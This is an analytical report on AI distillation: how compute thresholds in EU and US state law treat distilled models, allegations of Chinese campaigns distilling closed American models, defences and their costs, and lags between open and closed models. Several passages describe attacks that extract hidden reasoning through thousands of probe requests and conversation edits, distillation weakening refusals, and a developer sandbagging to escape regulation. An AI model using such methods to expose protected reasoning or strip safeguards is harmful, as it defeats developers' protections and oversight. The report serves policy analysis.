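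New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the law defines distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition includes fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning traces.

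The legislature removed this clause before it took effect. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the distillation clause and a $100 million cost test, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not add the compute used to train a separate teacher model.

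### A distilled model under each rule

Suppose a developer downloads Qwen2.5-32B and repeats DeepSeek's fine-tuning with 4.3 billion tokens from a frontier teacher model. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and produces 16 attempts for every one the developer keeps, generating the traces takes 2 × 1 trillion × 4.3 billion × 16, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Rule | What counts | Student | Threshold | Covered? |
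|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-impact capabilities | Base model, fine-tuning, private traces | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not presumed |
| EU, modified model | Fine-tuning | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| California | Base model and fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| New York, original distillation clause | Cost of distillation | Up to $117,000 | $5 million | No |
| New York, amended | Base model and fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

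(The New York cost figure uses the assumed price of $25 per million teacher tokens and treats that price as a compute cost, which the law might not.)

None of the compute or cost thresholds covers the student model. It would have fallen short of even the $5 million threshold in New York's original clause by a factor of more than 40. At the same price per token, a developer would have to buy 200 billion tokens of traces to reach that threshold. The clause targeted much larger projects than the ones that made cheap distillation famous.

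The EU would reach a different result if it counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total and the teacher was a frontier model. With o1 as the teacher, the total would be more than four times the EU threshold, based on Epoch AI's guess for o1's compute. With R1 as the teacher, the total would still be below the threshold.

R1's own compute, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put o1 above it, even though the two models scored within a point of each other on AIME 2024. Closing a loophole for distilled models would therefore not be enough to cover R1, because the threshold would also miss a capable model whose developer trained it efficiently.

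### The case for compute as a first filter

According to a recital of the AI Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. Scores can vary widely between models trained with the same compute, so the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP hardly meets that standard if used alone to identify capable models.

Training compute has practical advantages as a first filter. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but argues that it combines model size and the amount of training data in a number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers can also estimate it before a large training run, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance, whereas test scores are available only once a model exists. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is precise enough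 when models differ by factors of ten.

The filter is also not final. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and may support this with benchmark results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could use this power on a distilled model.

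The two corrections don't work equally well. A company above the threshold has a strong incentive to contest a wrong presumption, but a company below it has no duty to notify the Commission under the compute rule, so someone else has to notice the model and show what it can do. Many small developers fine-tune open-weight models, so regulators will probably notice some of these models late.

Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that a distilled model's abilities mostly come from a teacher above the threshold, so the teacher's developer should already have tested for dangerous ones. This argument is good for capabilities but weaker for safeguards, because distillation can pass on a skill while weakening the student's refusals, and testing the teacher with its safeguards in place doesn't show that. The argument also fails when the teacher is a model like R1, which is also below the threshold.

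### Possible replacements

Benchmarks are the most obvious alternative, and the Commission already has the power to add them to the Act's criteria. They measure capability directly, however a developer achieved it. But distilled models are the most likely to do well on a few tests and worse elsewhere. An AIME threshold set at o1's level would soon have covered small mathematics models that pose no unusual risk. It would also need constant revision, since the best models have now nearly saturated the test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale and accounts for their difficulty, so high scores on a few tests would distort it less. A company could still hold back its model's performance to avoid regulation.

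New York and California add a test of the developer's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's original law defined large developers by their spending on compute, and that the amendment defines them by revenue instead. Revenue is easy to check, and the rule spares small companies the heavier duties. However, revenue doesn't measure a model's capabilities, and a small company that distils a dangerous skill would be exempt. Both states use the revenue test alongside the compute threshold, so it doesn't extend the rules to models below 10²⁶ operations.

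A clause like the one New York dropped could bring distilled models back under regulation without counting the training compute of their whole lineage. Its cost limit would have to be much lower than $5 million to cover models like DeepSeek's students, and it would then also cover a great many harmless ones. Regulators would have to establish which teacher model a developer used, which is difficult when reasoning traces circulate in public datasets and model outputs are all over the web. Adding a test of whether the student has kept a dangerous capability would narrow the clause, but that test would then mostly determine which models are covered.

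For now, the EU seems more likely to change its compute threshold than to replace compute as the measure. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in California and New York, would exempt many ordinary models, but also Kimi K3 if the rough estimate of its training compute, 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is right.

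## Distillation from rivals' closed models

DeepSeek allows anyone to train on R1's traces, but the companies behind the leading closed models forbid rivals to train on theirs. In 2025 and 2026, these companies accused Chinese developers of doing it anyway. They have published large figures but little evidence that outsiders can check.

### What a closed model exposes

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a cloud partner's. They get answers, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, but not the model's parameters or its full token probabilities. Interconnects notes that this makes Hinton's kind of distillation impossible. The same limits rule out on-policy distillation in its usual form. A copier is left with trace fine-tuning, and wants the full reasoning for it.

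When Lù and Reddy removed the reasoning from their student's training data in an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, the student's gain on website tasks fell by about three quarters. This gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning helps. The loss should be larger in mathematics, where the answer to a problem may be a single number. Hiding the reasoning protects coding agents less well, because their commands and edits have to reach the customer's computer to be useful.

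OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1-preview from the start. Google's Gemini at first displayed its traces, which Muennighoff and colleagues used to build s1, but Google soon hid them too. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. Lù and Reddy's results suggest that such summaries may be worse training data than answers alone.

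### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body which the leading American developers founded, counts distillation as authorised in its *Issue Brief* (2026) if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. The distillation it calls "adversarial" often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), more narrowly defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities without permission, typically through fraud.

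Many cases fall between these definitions. Suppose a start-up pays for Claude under its own name, saves 5,000 answers and trains a competing model on them. It has broken a contract, but hidden nothing, and the scale is small. Universities have been in a similar position, because the terms of closed models have long banned training for "competitive purposes". Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about the ban until 2024. As of February 2026, he knew of no action against any of the smaller groups.

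### The accusations up to April 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after R1's release in early 2025. According to Interconnects, it accused DeepSeek of manipulating OpenAI's API to reveal hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI didn't publish data that would let others check this. Copied traces also aren't the only explanation for R1's performance, since R1-Zero came close to R1's score on AIME 2024 without learning from any teacher's traces. OpenAI's outputs did reach R1 through web pages in the pretraining data of V3, its base model, but that doesn't confirm that DeepSeek extracted hidden traces.

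Three companies, including OpenAI and Google, reported distillation attacks on their models in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, according to Just Security. Google said that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

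Anthropic gave the most detail. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

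These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic described them without publishing the underlying records. They also concern only access, and nobody outside the accused companies can see which exchanges those companies trained on or how much their models improved. Some of the exchanges weren't distillation in the sense used here, since DeepSeek had Claude grade other responses as part of reinforcement learning.

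The US government took up the accusation in April. In a White House memo, the adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that distillation can remove guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo cites "information" held by the government, which outsiders can't assess. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

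### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its largest model, Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that he had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

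Three US security agencies repeated the claim in September, again without showing how they knew. Anthropic, which runs Fable and could see the traffic, did not repeat it in a report published two days later. Anthropic did attribute 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but it described the Chinese campaigns as aimed at Opus, an older line of Claude models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by another company, Zhipu. The agencies may have had other sources, and Anthropic may have withheld information. There is good public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but not that it used Fable's outputs to train K3.

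The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about six weeks before Kratsios's accusation. Six weeks is long enough to collect traces and fine-tune on them, but hardly long enough to influence the pretraining of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

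The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but presents no logs, samples or model comparisons. Its conclusion about the "critical core" is based on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which don't show how well the Chinese models would have performed without the campaigns.

Some details in the agencies' account are wrong or badly worded. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them to train later updates, but the agencies don't distinguish updates from the original models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, when the stated period ended. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight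 model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would be authorised distillation by the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations as baseless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by 18 September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

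### Answers from Claude under another name

In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showing the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. According to the report, Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools.

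A distilled student model can later answer without the rival's model, whereas relaying requires the rival's model for every answer. If the charge is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude. Tests that outsiders run on downloaded copies of Moonshot's open-weight models don't have this problem.

To support the charge, Anthropic describes relayed material such as internal code and working passwords that an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company had typed into Kimi. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the relaying. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours.

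Chinese developers also get Claude's outputs without contacting Anthropic. Resellers known as "transfer stations" sell access to customers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and some also save and sell the conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic infers the service's purpose partly from its selection of models, which includes only Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

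### How large the volumes are

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long coding task, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much data was collected. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table uses the same assumption for the counts that Anthropic published in February and September.

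| Company | Period of the count | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 4–10 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
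| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion |

Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next large model. They contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not much less than the 4.3 billion that turned Qwen and Llama models into capable reasoning models. But those models had no reasoning training to begin with, whereas DeepSeek already had R1 and could generate its own traces, so the same amount of text from Claude would have added much less. DeepSeek also used some of the exchanges for grading and for rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects.

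Lambert's judgement was reasonable for the February figure, but the July figure is 80 times as high and covers only two weeks. He thought the volume of the larger February campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, had 20 billion tokens, and he considered a set ten times that size a sensible next step.

The assumed length of 10,000 tokens per exchange is probably wrong for Alibaba, because it would mean the company collected a tenth as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which is far too many for people typing questions. A coding agent resends much of the conversation with each step, so Alibaba must have collected far less distinct text than the estimate implies. Anthropic says the reasoning in these exchanges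 helped train three generations of Qwen models.

Even an exact token count would not give the number of useful traces, because some exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day stretch to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge answers and to reconstruct the software environments its customers had been working in.

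*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies. The figures come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they don't corroborate Anthropic's claims, and SCSP labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The total is much lower than the sum of the September counts. The June disclosure attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, a period that overlaps with the later count, so the two can't simply be added.

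It is unclear how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from these campaigns. Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial even to their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and SCSP cautions that a shrinking gap in benchmark scores doesn't establish why the gap is shrinking.

### Defences and what they cost

Hiding or summarising reasoning traces works only if users can't get the model to reveal them. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the methods that had worked. A defence that stops 99% of methods can therefore still fail if an attacker finds one that works and reuses it.

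With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API users from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's encrypted reasoning, because attackers had used such changes to expose the reasoning. This also restricts honest developers who edit or shorten long conversations. Outside researchers lose more, because they can't check how a closed model reached an answer, and a university team could no longer build something like s1 from Gemini's displayed traces.

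**Altering outputs**, one of the three measures that the September advisory recommends, means that the developer subtly changes its responses to suspected distillers so that a student model learns less from them. The agencies cite no test of how well this works, and the experiments on damaged traces suggest that it is difficult. Training on traces with wrong final answers only slightly reduced the performance of Li and colleagues' student model. Shuffling the reasoning steps reduced it far more, but a copier would notice the shuffling. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

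If the developer mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. This could happen often because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, requests for step-by-step reasoning, criticism of a draft or a justified grade are also ordinary uses. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 95% of the distillers' accounts and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 950 distillers and 1,980 honest customers. If all flagged accounts are equally active, about two thirds of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

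**Detection** depends on patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar, narrow requests. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, because distillers soon replace accounts banned one at a time. When it banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic's September report describes its newer safeguards but doesn't quantify their effect. Detection also works poorly against resellers who sell transcripts, because their customers may be asking ordinary questions.

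Honest users lose some privacy to efforts to detect distillation. Anthropic's account of what Kimi's customers typed shows how closely its investigators can read suspicious traffic. Customers may also have to prove their identity when Anthropic's systems flag them for possible reselling or for working from an unsupported country, and those who fail to do so lose their accounts.

A developer's defences may only divert distillers to other models. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's computer security skills, but Fable's safeguards made its outputs less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

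**Contract terms** cost the developer almost nothing and give it grounds to close accounts or sue. No one has measured their deterrent effect, and the alleged campaigns all went ahead despite them. They are most likely to deter universities and small American companies, which have a reputation to protect and are easy to sue. They don't bind someone who never had an account and finds a model's outputs in a public dataset.

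**Restricted release** has the clearest result against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. But this also keeps out paying customers and most independent researchers. Lambert argues that no leading company will soon stop selling API access to its models, and that others will train on the outputs as long as companies sell that access.

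### Law and proposed law

Existing American law fits these cases poorly. According to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, prosecutors can hardly reach defendants abroad under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The article adds that under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company would have to trace a particular ability in the rival's model to the outputs it lost. The dispute over K3 shows that this link is the hardest part to prove.

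In the April memo, the government promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The memo also said the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, called the plan "governmental fist-shaking" that would hardly frighten Chinese developers.

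The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further by creating a public list of offenders and using export controls and sanctions against them. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition, and 虎嗅网 reported in July that the whole House had passed it. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

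Critics have two main objections to the bill. It relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, so private companies could change what counts as an offence by rewriting their contracts. It also requires too little proof before the government names an offender, and could end up relying on what AI companies disclose. Critics want the definition of an offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence in each case and explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. Under that definition, the start-up that openly saved 5,000 answers would have a contract dispute with Anthropic but face no federal sanctions.

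The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bipartisan proposal introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, says that followers can "distill and steal" for 5% to 10% of what American companies spend. He gives no source for that figure, which is hard to reconcile with the cost of the base model that every distiller still needs.

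The American companies' position is awkward because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them, alleging that they trained on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, defended distillation in July as a valuable way of learning, but said those who violate privacy or break contracts should answer for it.

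## How quickly reasoning gains reach other developers

Leading open-weight models have usually come out two to six months after the closed models they matched on public benchmarks. They often lag further on government and private tests. Distillation helps followers keep up, but nobody has measured how much. The size of that effect matters for what would happen if the leading companies slowed down.

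### What counts as a lag

The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match a frontier score. In the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1 following OpenAI's o1, the lag can be anywhere from five weeks to eight and a half months.

| Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024 version) to R1 | AIME 2024 | 34 days |
| o1-preview to R1 | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 130 days |
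| o1-preview to R1's May 2025 update | Average of several reasoning benchmarks | 8.5 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the figure of 130 days, and the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives 8.5 months. The SemiAnalysis average includes Humanity's Last Exam, the test of specialist knowledge, and R1 started 12.1 points behind on that average. A follower can match the leader's score on a single mathematics test much sooner than on a broad set of tests.

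All three figures use release dates, so they leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished its restricted Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. Counted from mid-February, the lag would be 289 days, minus the time between Amazon finishing Ergo and releasing it.

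Mixing release dates with the dates when developers had models internally causes confusion. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at under two months by release dates, but the "true gap" at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. Mythos was also much stronger than Opus 4.6, so the six-month figure does not measure how long it took to match a given score.

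One can also measure the lag backward or forward in time. The backward lag is the time since the frontier first reached the score of a follower's new model. The forward lag is the time until a follower matches the leader's new model. *How far behind are open models?* raises the question of which date to assign to the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1. This gap was R1's backward lag in January 2025 and o1-preview's forward lag in September 2024, though nobody could know the forward lag at the time.

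Governments preparing for a new capability need to know the forward lag, which is how long open models will take to match the closed model that first reached it. Only the backward lag, which is how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, is available in time. Averaging past forward lags may give too low an estimate, because the average leaves out closed models that nobody has matched yet, and those may take the longest to match. The lag can also be overestimated, because the first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Both effects can make the closed frontier seem to have arrived earlier than it did.

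### The measurements

For each open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the day the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
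| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

A follower's lag is smallest when it releases a model and grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. If a follower releases a model every 90 days and each is 60 days behind at release, the lag grows from 60 to 150 days between releases and averages 105.

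Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to track how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points should correspond to almost seven months. This mismatch probably arises partly because closed models improve in jumps. If a closed model raises the record from 150 to 158, an open-weight model that later scores 152 counts as matching that model, although it has covered only a quarter of the jump.

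The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 163 on the index and that Fable 5.2 reached 174 by November. That is 11 points in about five months, nearly twice the usual rate. If the frontier keeps moving that fast, a developer that stays four months behind will trail by more points than it does now.

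Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim about the trend, that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

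Two halvings across three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the second depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it, which is 30% less than the lag in the reasoning era. The method also measures how long it takes to match the first model of an era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. Neither Raschka's lags nor Epoch AI's averages halve over the same period.

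Estimates for Chinese developers vary more. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American companies' lead at six to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and argues from this that export controls on chips can't preserve a lead. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, since seven months is an average over more than two years and two to three is a recent low.

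### Why public benchmarks may flatter followers

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is the best model for comparing evaluation methods because so many groups tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines mostly public benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own evaluations in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the model's hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

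| Tests | Tester | GLM-5.2 performed like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The public index gives the shortest lag, perhaps partly because developers can prepare for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that a company can build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Unusual tests tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on photographs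 of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best of them, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

But the difference can't all come from preparing for public tests, because AISI's short tasks gave about the same lag as the public index. GLM-5.2 did worse on the long attacks. One of them requires 32 steps across a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Distilled students also lose the most performance on long tasks, so a follower that had relied on copied traces might well show this pattern, but so might one that had done less reinforcement learning.

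AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer long attacks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

The three American security agencies that published September's advisory call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development. Anthropic presents it as one of three reasons why Chinese models are so close to American ones, along with talent and loopholes in the export controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries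 the Reuters story, links these methods to China's efforts to offset American limits on chips. The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they can't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

Nathan Lambert thinks distilling from a rival's model helps less than it used to. In his account, developers use the rival's traces mostly in an early round of fine-tuning, with roughly a million prompts. They then spend much longer generating and filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning supplied most of the gain over the base model when developers did little reinforcement learning, but it now supplies less. Lambert expects a rival's traces to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead.

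His view has good technical grounds. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and training on copied traces is a cheap way to get one, but R1-Zero reached that point without them. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could use open-weight teachers or pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies do with their own experts. That would cost more and take longer. NVIDIA's AceReason experiments also support his view. One student model had trained on more of R1's traces than another, and reinforcement learning removed most of its lead. However, both students had learned from many traces, so the experiment doesn't show how a student without any would have done.

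In an April essay, Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not to close it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, also of Epoch AI, is more cautious. He and Wu analyzed the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai but left open how much followers save by copying. Denain discussed distillation and the Chinese lag with Lambert in September. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he was struck by how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

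### What could separate the causes

In a post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, sort the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. Domestic chips, talent and data are homegrown. Smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from abroad and help from American models in daily work all derive from the United States. (A training environment is a set of tasks with an automatic checker, on which a developer can run reinforcement learning.)

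These causes should leave different traces in the record:

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Distillation | The lag grows after followers lose access, and is longest where closed models refuse to answer |
| Compute | The lag follows the supply of chips, with a delay |
| Talent and published methods | Followers match new abilities even when leaders hide the outputs |
| Bought environments | Followers do well on tasks like those for sale and worse on others |

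SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index show the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024 "at least", so most of the narrowing came before the documented campaigns, and the gap grew while they were under way. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause of the catch-up up to R1. However, earlier copying may have gone unrecorded, and the gap might have widened more in 2025 without the campaigns.

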